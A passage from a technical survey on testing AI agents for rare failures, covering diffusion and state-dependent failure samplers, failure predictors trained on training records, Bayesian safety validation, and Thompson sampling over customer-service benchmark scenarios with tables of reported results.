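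5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches failure.

The F-16 autopilot experiment used the lowest 30% instead of the median. Giving the network the requested robustness as an input helps it generalise from near misses to failures. On a two-dimensional problem, training took four rounds with this input and eight without it.

Delecki and colleagues compared DiFS with adaptive stress testing and with a cross-entropy sampler that used two Gaussians. Each method got 50,000 simulations on the two simplest problems and 100,000 on the other three. The table shows averages over five repetitions for the two largest problems, where the sampler sets 400 and 1,200 numbers per run. "Covered" means the share of true failures with a generated sample nearby.

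| Method | Lander: draws that fail | Lander: covered | F-16: draws that fail | F-16: covered | F-16: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiFS | 67% | 88% | 69% | 98% | 7.6 |
| Two Gaussians | 0% | none | 42% | 34% | 0.7 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% | 41% | 0.2% | 12.9 |

The two Gaussians never found a lander failure. On the F-16, the share of their samples that failed had a standard deviation of 41 percentage points. The number of dimensions was probably the problem there, since the F-16 failures showed no sign of separate regions. The two-dimensional problem is better evidence about separate regions because it had two, one for each Gaussian. The Gaussians still covered less than half of the true failures, while DiFS covered 84%.

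A true failure counts as covered if a generated sample is closer to it than its fifth-nearest neighbour among the other true failures. A perfect sampler that drew 1,000 failures would cover about 97% of another 1,000 true failures, so 98% on the F-16 is as good as perfect. Coverage is less sensitive to whether the sampler draws from each region in the right proportion. If the true failures were split evenly between left and right, a sampler that drew nine on the left for every one on the right would still cover about 80%. The training procedure doesn't use importance weights, so the proportions aren't guaranteed to be right.

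Importance weights are also harder to compute for diffusion models than for flows. Diffusion sampling usually adds fresh noise at every step, so many paths can lead to the same sample, and its density is a sum over all of them. Approximations exist, but Delecki and colleagues don't use DiFS to estimate failure rates. A tester can use DiFS to collect varied failures and a different sampler to estimate how often they happen.

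Later work has applied diffusion models mainly to driving. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) generates errors in what a car observes and, like DiFS, measures the failure rate, coverage, and how closely the samples match the common kinds of failure. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) trains smaller models to imitate diffusion models. These faster samplers support a planner designed to get the car to its destination without a collision.

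### Sequences of disturbances

When disturbances occur throughout an episode, a simple distribution can represent several failure regions if it depends on the current state. Suppose a controller receives 20 pushes, each to the left or right with equal probability, and fails if at least 18 go the same way. The table compares three samplers.

| Sampler | Runs that fail | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
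| Each push goes right with probability 50% | 0.04% | Left and right |
| Each push goes right with probability 90% | 68% | Right only |
| Each push follows the present lean with probability 90% | 71% | Left and right |

Left and right pushes are equally common among the failures, so the best-fitting fixed distribution is the nominal one, which is no improvement. If an uneven batch shifts the fit toward one side, the sampler finds many failures but misses half of the kinds, and its estimate of the failure rate is about 50% too low. This is similar to the cross-entropy sampler's 54% underestimate on the simulated pendulum. The third sampler chooses the first push at random and then favors pushes in the same direction.

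The state-dependent sampler that Delecki and colleagues tested on the pendulum uses a neural network to set the mean and spread of a Gaussian for the next disturbance. Each Gaussian has a single peak, but complete runs can form several clusters. The sampler provides exact densities, but as in NASA's resampling method, a run's weight is the product of the weights of its steps, so weights can vary enormously between long runs.

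To train the network, the program keeps a set of runs and, in each round, proposes a replacement for every run. It always accepts a replacement with a higher weight under a smoothed version of the failure distribution, and sometimes accepts one with a lower weight. It then refits the network to the set. The final estimate uses all runs, including rejected ones, so the 50,000 runs per trial covered both training and estimation.

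As with the pendulum, the fixed distribution favoured one kind of failure in the aircraft collision test. It mostly sent the other aircraft in from below, whereas the state-dependent sampler used approaches from above and below. On the F-16, the state-dependent sampler learned to increase the error in the measured roll angle just before the autopilot would have pulled up, which delayed the manoeuvre.

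A tester who has to fix the context in advance can use part of this idea. In the driving benchmark with 20 lead-car actions, each action's distribution could depend on the earlier actions instead of the agent's state. The sampler could then learn that braking is most dangerous after acceleration, and the weight would still be a simple product.

### Regions that no draw has reached

These experiments support the claim that richer samplers can find more kinds of failure in the same number of runs. The evidence is strongest for DiFS and the state-dependent sampler, whose tests gave every method an equal number of runs. However, each method's developers ran the comparisons, and they mostly tested systems with hand-written controllers. A trained agent might have many more failure regions, or less regular ones. The methods also used tens of thousands of runs, so the results don't show that a flow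 or diffusion model would beat a simple mixture with only 1,000.

A flexible sampler can still miss a failure region. The fitting rule uses only contexts the program has drawn, so it does nothing to direct probability elsewhere. A close fit can make discovery less likely. Suppose the two-region example has a third failure region between 0.50 and 0.51 that no early draw has hit. The single Gaussian wastes most of its draws in that area, so it would hit the region about six times in 400 draws. The hand-built flow would have only a 15% chance of hitting it at least once. If 80 of the 400 draws came from the nominal distribution, those 80 alone would have a 55% chance of hitting it at least once.

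Flows can also give inaccurate estimates when there is only one failure region. Helal and Elvira tested an earlier single-flow method on a problem with 51 variables. Over 100 repetitions, its estimates averaged 78% below the true failure rate, even though it used about four times as many evaluations as their own method. Their method's estimates were within 1% of the true rate on average.

Whether a sampler finds a new region depends largely on the score. The first 10,000 nominal landings had less than a 1% chance of including a failure, but DiFS still found failures on both sides of the pad, because the distance to the edge measured how close each landing came to missing. In the maze, by contrast, a closed trapdoor has no effect on the agent's return, so there are no near misses to guide the search, and the tester has to rely on reference samples to find an open one.

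## Predicting failures before running the agent

The samplers described so far learn from runs of the agent under test. If failures are very rare and each episode only passes or fails, they have nothing to fit. A failure predictor can learn from other data, such as records of the agent's training. It is a model, often a small neural network, that takes a context $c$ and returns an estimate $\hat f(c)$ of the probability that the agent fails there. Computing a prediction takes far less time than running an episode, so a program can check thousands of contexts and run the agent in only a few of them. Engineers also call the model a surrogate, because it stands in for the real run.

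### From a predictor to a sampler

Screening is the simplest way to use a predictor. The program draws $n$ contexts from the nominal distribution, runs the agent in the one where the predictor rates failure most likely, and repeats this with fresh draws until the agent fails. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) used screening to test trained agents in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. They drew fresh contexts each time to keep the tests varied, because an imperfect predictor's highest prediction may be a mistake. With a perfect predictor, running the single worst context repeatedly would find a failure fastest.

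Screening is a poor basis for estimating a failure rate. If $F(c)$ is the share of nominal contexts with a lower prediction than $c$, the sampler's distribution is

$$q(c) = p(c)\;n\,F(c)^{n-1}$$

With $n$ = 10,000, the program runs a context from outside the top 0.1% of predictions about once in 22,000 times. Any failure in such a context would have a very large importance weight.

For estimation, Uesato and colleagues used rejection sampling instead:

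1. Draw a context from the nominal distribution.
2. Accept it with probability $\sqrt{\hat f(c)}$, and otherwise discard it.
3. Run the agent in the accepted context.

The accepted contexts follow the square-root rule for the lowest-variance estimate, using the predicted failure probability in place of the true one. Each has weight $Z/\sqrt{\hat f(c)}$, where $Z$ is the average of $\sqrt{\hat f}$ over nominal contexts. The program can compute $Z$ very precisely because the calculation uses only predictions.

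If the predictions for the delivery robot were correct, the program would accept 10% of dry trips, 32% of wet trips and 71% of icy trips. It would accept about one trip in eight overall, so 1,000 test trips would take about 8,000 predictions. A tester can instead reweight, by predicting the outcome for a large pool of nominal contexts and then drawing from the pool in proportion to $\sqrt{\hat f}$. This is more convenient if rejection would discard nearly everything.

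### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

One agent in the 2018 experiments controlled a simulated humanoid. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Testing it for as many episodes as it had trained would yield two or three falls, far too few to train a neural network. But the agent had fallen much more often during training, and the training records contained those falls.

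Uesato and colleagues trained the predictor on these records. Its inputs were the context, the stage of training and, for the humanoid, the amount of random noise added to the agent's actions during training. The researchers used only the last 150,000 episodes for a driving agent and the last 200,000 for the humanoid, leaving out the beginning of training, when the agent failed almost everywhere.

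This works only if weaker versions of the agent fail in contexts related to those where the final version fails. In the ideal case, the failure probability of version $\theta$ splits into two factors,

$$f(c,\theta) = g(c)\,h(\theta)$$

where $g$ is the difficulty of the context and $h$ the weakness of the version. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the final one, its records contain 100 times as many failures from which to learn $g$. The final version's $h$ remains hard to learn, but this does no harm. Screening uses only the order of the predictions, and in rejection sampling, a constant factor cancels between $\sqrt{\hat f}$ and $Z$. A predictor that overestimated every failure probability tenfold would choose the same tests.

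### A racing car and a standing humanoid

In the driving test, 12 numbers described the shape of a track in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, and hitting a wall counted as a failure. In the humanoid test, the context was a starting pose, and the agent failed if its head dropped below 0.7 metres. Uesato and colleagues trained five agents for each test, and the figures for finding a failure are medians over those five.

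| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find a failure by ordinary testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find a failure by screening | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate by ordinary testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate by rejection sampling | 750 | 15,000 |

Screening found failures with 198 times fewer episodes than ordinary testing in driving and 3,100 times fewer with the humanoid. It chose each context from 1,000 candidates in driving and 10,000 with the humanoid. With ten times as many candidates, the median number of episodes needed to find a failure fell further, to 3 in driving and 11 with the humanoid, so even the predictor's most extreme choices were good. The savings in time were smaller because training the predictor took 5 minutes for driving and 70 for the humanoid. Including training, screening was 27 times faster for driving and 61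 times faster for the humanoid, where ordinary testing took about three days per failure.

An estimate counted as successful if it was within a factor of three of the true failure rate, and the table gives the number of episodes needed for a 95% chance of success. The number of episodes fell 14-fold and 34-fold. These reductions are smaller than for screening, which can stop at the first failure.

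Uesato and colleagues interpret these savings as evidence of good coverage, since the estimates would vary widely if the sampler rarely drew some failures. They also compared the estimates with failure rates measured in 5 million ordinary driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones, because low variation alone would be weak evidence, as the trapdoor example showed. A factor of three is a lenient standard, since a sampler that missed half of all failures would still pass, but they report a clear advantage at stricter tolerances too.

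Uesato and colleagues compared their predictor only with ordinary testing. They left out the cross-entropy method because it works badly when outcomes are just pass or fail, but the humanoid's lowest head height would have been a natural graded score. The factor of 3,100 therefore doesn't show how a predictor compares with a sampler that learns from near misses.

They also used the predictor to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training. Ordinary testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The version they picked with the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one they would have picked with ordinary testing. The failure rate rose and fell during training, so the last version was not necessarily the safest.

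### Searching for the highest prediction

Screening can only choose from the contexts that were sampled. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) presents Indago, a tool that changes a context step by step to raise its predicted failure probability. It starts from a context in which the agent failed during training. One version uses hill climbing, which tries several small changes and keeps the best. Another uses a genetic algorithm, which also combines parts of two contexts. Both use the predictor's gradient to find the setting that affects the prediction most.

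The experiments tested agents on three tasks: parking a car among other cars, walking in a humanoid body, and driving a small car along a track. Each method chose 100 contexts and had 5 seconds to search for each one (30 for driving). In the two simulators with randomness, a context counted as a failure if the agent failed in more than half of ten runs. The table gives the average number of failures over ten repetitions.

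| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random contexts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Replaying training failures | 31 | 1 | 13 |
| Screening, as in the 2018 study | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Indago, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Indago, genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |

Hill climbing found 50% more failures than screening on average across the three tasks, though the two found the same number in parking. The genetic algorithm found the most overall, but its 42 driving failures were nearly all of one kind. Those failures scored 13 for diversity, compared with 87 for hill climbing, on a scale from 0 (all failures fall into one group of behaviour) to 100 (failures are spread evenly). Biagiola and Tonella therefore prefer hill climbing. They also resumed training on the failing contexts, and the agents learned to complete all of them, so none was impossible.

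The predictors were poor classifiers by ordinary standards. On held-out training records, they detected only 17% of failures in parking, 48% for the humanoid and 12% in driving. Of the contexts they flagged, 24%, 62% and 25% respectively were failures. Biagiola and Tonella preferred fewer false alarms to fewer misses because each false alarm wastes a run. That is sensible for collecting failures, but a safe rating from the driving predictor is very weak evidence of safety, since it also rated 88% of the failures in those records as safe.

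### Whether weak and strong agents fail alike

Replaying training failures gives the most direct evidence on whether weak and strong agents fail in the same contexts. In parking, the final agent failed in 31 of 100 contexts where earlier versions had failed, compared with about one in 100 random contexts. In driving, it failed in 13 of 100 replayed contexts. For the humanoid, replaying old failures was no better than random testing.

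Uesato and colleagues saw a similar pattern with their own humanoid. Replaying its training failures took a median of 10,000 episodes to produce a fall, 11 times better than ordinary testing but about 300 times worse than screening. One of the five agents had learned to handle every context in which it had fallen during training. The old failures therefore still showed which kinds of pose were dangerous, even though the agent could now cope with nearly all of the individual poses. (Some of the old falls may also have resulted from the noise in the agent's actions.)

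Biagiola and Tonella also tested agents for which the old training failures were no longer informative. They trained new agents in easier environments, for example without other parked cars or with gentler curves. Replaying the old failures produced one failure in parking, one with the humanoid and two in driving. Indago, starting from random contexts with a predictor trained on the same records, found about three in each. A different predictor estimated how close the agent had come to failing, as measured by the time taken to park, how near the humanoid came to falling, and how far the car strayed from the centre of the track. It found 3 failures in parking, 12 with the humanoid and 10 in driving. The near misses in the training records were therefore more useful than the failures, which numbered fewer than 20 each in parking and driving.

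If weak and strong agents fail in different contexts, the predictor may select contexts that the agent has since mastered. The tester notices this mistake because the runs pass. The predictor may also miss contexts where only the final agent fails, and the tester may not notice that.

Suppose early versions of the delivery robot drove slowly and hardly ever slipped on ice, while the final version learned to drive fast and fails on half of its icy trips. A predictor trained on the early versions might estimate a 0.01% chance of failure on ice. Screening would then pick wet pavement almost every time. Rejection sampling would accept 1% of icy trips instead of 71%, so a test of 1,000 trips would include less than one icy trip on average. About two-thirds of such tests would find no failure on ice, and those tests would estimate an average overall failure rate of 1.8% instead of the true 2.3%.

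Agents can change in this way, as Kang and colleagues' walking robot did after fine-tuning. A tester should be especially careful with records from before a large change in the reward or the training environment.

### Learning the predictor during the test

Testers who did not train the agent themselves may have no training records. They have to train the predictor on the test runs, so each run has to improve the predictor as well as test the agent. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, used a Gaussian process, with $\hat\sigma(c)$ for the uncertainty of its prediction. In every round $t$, their method chooses one context by each of three rules:

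- **Unexplored areas:** choose the context with the highest $\hat\sigma(c)\,p(c)^{1/(at)}$, where $a$ is a constant.
- **The failure boundary:** choose the context with the highest $\big[\hat f(c)(1-\hat f(c)) + 0.1\,\hat\sigma(c)\big]\,p(c)^{1/(at)}$. The product $\hat f(1-\hat f)$ is largest where the predictor gives failure a probability of one half.
- **Likely failures:** draw from the nominal distribution, but only among contexts where $\hat f(c) + 0.1\,\hat\sigma(c)$ is at least 0.5.

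The exponent $1/(at)$ shrinks as the test goes on, so early rounds favour contexts that are common in use, while later rounds treat rare contexts almost equally.

Moss and colleagues tested the rules separately and together on an artificial problem with two settings and two square failure regions, one less likely than the other. Each version had 90 runs, and the table gives averages over five repetitions.

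| Rules used | Runs that failed | Error in the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplored areas | 4% | 4% |
| Failure boundary | 41% | 94% |
| Likely failures | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 4% |

The boundary rule alone found many failures, but its estimate of the failure rate was almost worthless because nothing stopped it from concentrating on a single region. Exploration alone gave nearly as good an estimate as all three rules together, but found only about 4 failures instead of 27. A tester who wants only the failure rate could therefore use exploration alone on a problem this simple.

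The main application was a neural network that finds the runway in images from an approaching aircraft's camera. It is a perception system rather than an agent. The context was the distance to the runway and the angle of approach. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 simulated images. At the estimated failure rate of 0.58%, sampling from the nominal distribution would have produced about 6 misses. Moss and colleagues report that the method was being used to supplement the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

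In their rejection sampling, Uesato and colleagues used predictions only to decide where to run the agent, and computed the failure rate from real outcomes. Moss and colleagues' estimate of 0.58% is computed from the predictions themselves. For systems without randomness, they predict the outcome at each point of a 500 × 500 grid and add up the nominal probabilities of the predicted failures. Any failure region that the predictor misses adds nothing to the estimate, and a finer grid would not fix this. They had no independent measurement of the runway detector's failure rate to check the estimate against.

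When chance affects the outcome, their method does use weighted real outcomes. In a one-dimensional navigation problem, 9% of its runs failed, compared with 0.041% of nominal runs. The method would be difficult to apply to more settings, since a grid with 500 values for each of ten settings has about 10²⁷ points. The time needed to fit the Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of runs.

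### Four robot policies

In *FATE-VLA* (June 2026), Kanwal, Valle and colleagues applied a similar idea to four vision-language-action models. A simulated robot had to pick up one of seven objects, and the context was the object, its position and its orientation. Each method generated 200 scenes, with ten repetitions.

Testing begins with adaptive random testing, which draws several candidate scenes and runs the one that differs most from all the scenes already run. After at least one success and one failure, the program trains a decision tree or a random forest (a group of decision trees whose predictions it averages) and retrains it after every scene. In the "sorting" version, it puts the candidates in order of how different they are and runs the first that the predictor expects to fail. In the "weighted" version, it draws some candidates near earlier failures and runs the one with the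 highest score,

$$\alpha\,\hat f(c) + (1-\alpha)\,d(c)$$

where $d(c)$ is the distance from the nearest scene already run, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Here α is a weight, not a tail fraction. It rises from near 0 to 0.85 over the test, so difference from earlier scenes always counts for at least 15%.

The table gives the median percentage of scenes in which each model failed. The last column is for the best of four versions that use a predictor.

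| Model | Random scenes | Diversity only | With a predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7 | 38.0 | 60.0 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 65.3 |
| π0 | 54.0 | 55.5 | 73.7 |
| OpenVLA | 95.3 | 95.7 | 97.5 |

The paper's headline gain of 29.7%, for GR00T-N1.6, is in percentage points. In 200 scenes, that is about 131 failures instead of 71, or 83% more. Diversity alone added at most 1.5 points for any model, so nearly all of the gain came from the predictor. OpenVLA failed so often that the choice of method made little difference.

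Both GR00T tests used the same model and differed only in the choice of scenes, but Kanwal and colleagues also describe the result as a drop in the model's success rate from 64.4% to 34.7%.

Some versions concentrated on too few objects. On GR00T-N1.6, the sorting version with a random forest exposed failures with only 85% of the objects, compared with 96% for random scenes. The weighted version reached 97%, and its failure rate was just 2.5 points lower, so it is the better choice for a general test.

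A predictor is easy to train for these models because even random scenes produce plenty of failures. An agent like the 2018 humanoid would almost certainly pass all of the first 200 runs, so the program would never train a predictor. Kanwal and colleagues also note that they tested only one task, with few objects and only in simulation.

### When the predictor is confidently wrong

If a tester runs the agent in contexts that a predictor rates as dangerous, the tester can correct overestimates when the agent passes. But if the predictor underestimates the danger of a context, the agent may never run there, and the mistake remains. Retraining the predictor doesn't help as long as the new data come from contexts chosen the same way.

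Uesato and colleagues built one safeguard into the humanoid's predictor. It compares each new pose with the 32 most similar ones in the training records and computes

$$\hat f(c) = \frac{b + \sum_{\text{failures}} w_i}{2b + \sum_{\text{all}} w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the similarity of the recorded pose and $b$ is a learned constant. If nothing in the records resembles the new pose, all the similarities are near zero and the prediction is one half, so the pose is likely to get a test. This protects against unfamiliar contexts but not against the icy trips, since the records would contain many icy trips that the slower versions of the robot had completed.

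They also point out that a predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates failure probabilities. Overestimating them all by the same factor doesn't help, because the factor cancels and the sampler neglects the same contexts as before.

Other safeguards change how strongly the sampler follows the predictor. Uesato and colleagues allow exponents other than one half in the acceptance probability $\hat f(c)^{1/2}$, and a smaller exponent makes the probabilities more equal across contexts. They also note that weighted estimates remain correct on average if the predictions stay above a positive minimum. A tester can ensure this by raising all lower predictions to a chosen floor. A tester can also use reference samples. The table shows how these choices would affect the 1,000-trip test of the robot whose predictor is wrong about ice.

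| Method | Chance of seeing no failure on ice |
|---|---|
| Rejection sampling with exponent 1/2 | 66% |
| One trip in five from the nominal distribution | 26% |
| Exponent 1/4 | 23% |
| No prediction below 1% | 1.5% |

The floor has almost no downside here because the prediction for dry pavement, which makes up 90% of trips, is already 1%. For an agent that fails once in 100,000 episodes, a 1% floor would put nearly all the tests in safe contexts, so the tester would have to set the floor much lower and get less protection.

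Uesato and colleagues also suggest running ordinary testing alongside the predictor, with the same number of episodes. If ordinary testing finds several failures, the tester uses its estimate, and otherwise uses the predictor's. The whole test therefore never needs more than twice as many episodes as ordinary testing alone. But if failures are very rare, ordinary testing probably won't find the ones the predictor misses. With the humanoid, 15,000 ordinary episodes would have an 87% chance of containing no fall.

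The most direct check is to run the agent in a random sample of the contexts that the predictor rejected. If the agent passes all 300 contexts in a sample of 300, its failure rate in rejected contexts is below 1% with 95% confidence, however bad the predictor is. Getting a bound as low as the humanoid's actual failure rate would require about 330,000 episodes without a fall, which is more episodes than the agent's entire training used.

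## Choosing test scenarios for language-model agents

An agent built on a language model can serve customers by talking with them and calling software tools, for example to look up and cancel a booking. Its context includes the task, the user, how reliably the tools work and what is at stake. Most of these have no natural order, unlike friction or speed. Each run also costs money, and the agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time. Testers therefore usually start from a fixed list of contexts, called scenarios, and decide how many times to run each one.

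### What makes up a scenario

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of customer-service tasks. In its airline part, the agent has 13 tools, a written company policy, and a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Another language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct result and checks that the agent gave the customer any required information. The airline part has 50 tasks, and a similar retail part has 115.

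The outcome of a task varies between runs because both language models can word things differently each time. GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 tests, passed about 61% of retail runs, but its chance of passing the same task in all eight runs was just under 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance, that figure would be only 2%. Some tasks must therefore be much harder for the agent than others, and a learned sampler needs failures to cluster in this way.

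A retail episode cost about $0.61 to run at 2024 prices. At that rate, the 30,000 failure-free episodes needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would cost about $18,000.

Other researchers have varied the user and the tools. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) gives simulated customers different emotions across 580 tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with tools that failed with probability 0.2, renamed or reformatted tools, and reworded instructions. Most models handled the faults and format changes well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. Like the warehouse layouts, different wordings have no order that a parametric sampler could use.

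A failure matters more when the stakes are higher. Misreading a baggage allowance and canceling the wrong flight each count as one failure, but the cancellation may be impossible to undo.

### Thompson sampling

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) treats testing as dividing a budget of runs among scenarios. Each scenario has a fixed impact score $I_i$, which is 5 if the task calls for an irreversible action, 4 if it calls for another change that involves payment or confirmation, 3 for any other change, and 1 if the task only looks things up. A run scores $I_i$ points if the agent fails and 0 if it passes, and the aim is to maximize the total score within the budget.

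A tester who always ran the scenario with the most failures so far might miss a worse one that happened to pass its first run. Thompson sampling reduces this risk by choosing each option with the probability that it is the best one, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. For each scenario, the program keeps a Beta distribution over the unknown failure probability:

$$\theta_i \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1+\text{failures}_i,\;1+\text{passes}_i)$$

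For each run, the method draws one value of $\theta_i$ per scenario and picks the scenario with the highest $I_i\,\theta_i$. A scenario with few runs has a wide distribution over $\theta_i$, so its draw is sometimes high enough for it to be run again.

Suppose there are two scenarios, a cancellation with impact 5 and a correction to a passenger's details with impact 3. The table shows how often the program would choose the cancellation next.

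| Results so far | Chance of running the cancellation next |
|---|---|
| No runs | 70% |
| Cancellation passed 3 times, correction failed once | 18% |
| Cancellation passed 10 times, correction failed once | 4% |

The program favours the cancellation at first only because of its impact. After the agent passes it three times, the cancellation is less likely than the correction to earn points, but three runs are weak evidence, so the program still picks it about one time in six.

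This basic version learns about each scenario separately. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's main version also uses 17 features of the task, such as whether it involves a payment, a change of date or several flights. All of them come from the task's definition, so they are available before the first run. After every run, the program refits a simple failure predictor (a logistic regression) to the results from all scenarios, and its prediction $\hat f_i$ counts as much as two extra runs:

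$$\theta_i \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(1+2\hat f_i+\text{failures}_i,\;\;1+2(1-\hat f_i)+\text{passes}_i\big)$$

If the predictor gives an untested scenario a 90% chance of failure, the distribution becomes Beta(2.8, 1.2), with a mean of 0.7 instead of 0.5. Failures in one payment task can therefore lead the program to test other payment tasks.

### A replay of 824 recorded runs

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury tested the strategies on recorded runs instead of running the agent afresh for each one. They collected 824 runs of a GPT-4o agent in 70 airline scenarios, 50 from τ-bench and 20 of their own, with 6 to 17 runs per scenario. Whenever a strategy chose a scenario, a program gave it one of that scenario's recorded results and removed the result from the pool. They repeated this 30 times in different random orders, using the same orders for every strategy.

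The uniform baseline goes through the scenarios in turn, and the random baseline picks at random from those with results left. Two "greedy" baselines pick at random in 10% of runs. In the rest, one chooses the scenario with the highest observed failure rate, and the other chooses the one with the highest observed failure rate times impact. The table compares each strategy's points with those of an oracle that has all the results in advance.

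| Strategy | 50 runs | 100 runs | 300 runs | 700 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 25% | 26% | 37% | 81% |
| Random | 24% | 26% | 37% | 82% |
| Greedy, failure rate | 67% | 76% | 70% | 99.9% |
| Greedy, failure rate × impact | 82% | 81% | 83% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling, no features | 82% | 78% | 90% | 99.7% |
| Thompson sampling, with features | 86% | 80% | 90% | 99.7% |

With 50 runs, Thompson sampling with features scored 215 points, compared with 62 for uniform testing. The reported costs and failures per dollar imply that it found about 44 failures with an average impact of 4.9, while uniform testing found about 22 with an average impact of 2.9. The 3.5-fold gain therefore came from finding both more failures and more serious ones. Much of the increase in seriousness required no learning, because the program had the impact scores from the start.

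The greedy strategy that used impact did nearly as well at this budget. The task features added about 11 points to Thompson sampling's score, as much as two more failures with irreversible actions would add. They helped at 50 and 100 runs, when most scenarios had few results of their own, but made no clear difference after that.

Thompson sampling had its clearest advantage over the better greedy strategy at 300 runs, where it earned 906 points compared with 830. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury attribute this to the greedy strategy's rate of random choices, which stays at 10% however much it has learned. The greedy strategy also gives a scenario a score of zero if it passes its first run, so a scenario that fails half of the time has an even chance of being put aside at once.

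### Why the advantage shrinks

Uniform testing used 34% of its runs on the 24 scenarios that never failed in the recordings. With a budget of 50 runs, Thompson sampling with features used only 2.8% on them. This advantage cannot last, because the replay's 824 runs contain only about 350 failures. Once a strategy has drawn most of those, the rest of its runs have to be passes.

After 700 runs, a strategy has only 124 recorded results left unused. About 280 of the recorded results come from scenarios that never fail, so even a perfect strategy has to use about 156 of them, or 22% of its runs. The adaptive strategies used 22% to 23% of their runs on these scenarios. Uniform testing catches up because 700 runs cover 85% of the recorded results, which include most of the failures.

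In a live test, a failing scenario could be rerun without limit, so a strategy that earned as many points for a repeated failure as for a new one could run the same few scenarios indefinitely. The replay allows at most 17 runs per scenario, so it probably makes the strategy look more varied than it would be in practice. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that more failures do not necessarily mean more kinds of failure. A tester could lower a scenario's impact score each time it fails, much as Q-DEG raises the threshold for cells where it has already found failures.

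### What the replay leaves open

About 43% of uniform runs in this experiment failed. If each scenario failed only once in 100 runs, the first 50 runs would contain half a failure on average, leaving Thompson sampling and the predictor little to learn from. The results also come from one agent built on a 2024 model, so they don't show how well the strategy would work on a newer one.

The replay is meant to find failures, not to measure how often they happen. After 50 runs, at least 20 of the 70 scenarios are still untested. The observed failure rates of the others tend to be too low, because the program is more likely to abandon a scenario after a lucky series of passes than after a series of failures. To estimate the overall failure rate, a tester needs separate runs in every scenario, weighted by how common each scenario is in use.

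Some of the recorded failures may also come from errors in the benchmark. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in 25 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the policy the agent had to follow. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury used the original tasks unmodified. An agent may fail every run of a task whose expected answer is wrong, so an adaptive strategy would run that task more than almost any other. Testers should therefore read the conversations from the most-selected scenarios and confirm the results on fresh tasks.

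Scenarios that the agent never fails can also be misleading, because some may test very little. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, because the correct response to those tasks leaves the database unchanged. In response to such problems, *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor to τ-bench, states each task's purpose and adds separate checks on what the agent does and says.

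### Noise, hidden cells and spreading hazards

Some settings for language-model agents are numeric, and a tester might hope to fit a Gaussian or Beta sampler to them. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, varied several such settings in a game on a square grid. The agent has to collect three keys and leave through a door. It sees only the 5 × 5 cells around it, and has to use energy to look further or to reveal hidden cells.

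With all the difficulties switched on, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each won between 22% and 50% of games, depending on the size of the grid. A fifth model, Qwen3, won almost none. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka then switched everything off and varied one setting at a time for the other four:

- **Noise** makes the agent misread some cells. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro won more often with moderate noise than with none, while Gemini 3 Flash did worse at high levels.
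- **Hidden cells** sharply reduced GPT-5.2's win rate even at small to moderate shares. Gemini 3 Pro improved at intermediate shares. GPT-5 mini did badly when few cells were hidden but much better at the highest share.
- **Hazard spread** is the probability that a dangerous cell spreads to a neighbouring one. Higher values generally lowered win rates, and Gemini 3 Flash's collapsed, but Gemini 3 Pro's stayed fairly stable.

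They also moved the agent to another part of the grid at fixed intervals. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the moves came every 10 steps, perhaps because they helped it explore, but it did worse at intermediate intervals.

Each point in these comparisons is an average over only five games, so some of the peaks and dips are probably chance. If an agent wins half of its games at two different settings, its measured win rates will differ by at least 40 percentage points about a third of the time. The change in GPT-5 mini has some further support, because the average number of times it paid to reveal cells rose from 0 to 2.6 per game as the share of hidden cells increased. This suggests it started to investigate only when much of the grid was hidden.

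If the patterns are real, they are a problem for a sampler that can only favour one end of a range or a single peak. A sampler fitted to one agent could also mislead a tester about another. For example, a sampler that had learned to hide many cells from GPT-5.2 would miss the low shares of hidden cells at which GPT-5 mini has trouble. Failure predictors trained on records from a different model could mislead testers in the same way.

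A safer approach is to treat a few levels of each setting as separate scenarios and use Thompson sampling to divide the runs among them. This requires no assumption about how neighbouring levels compare. Checking first how the win rate varies across levels takes many more than five games per level. Even with 50 games, a 50% win rate has a standard error of 7 percentage points, and playing 50 games at five levels of each of four settings would take 1,000 games per agent.

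### Stress and temptation

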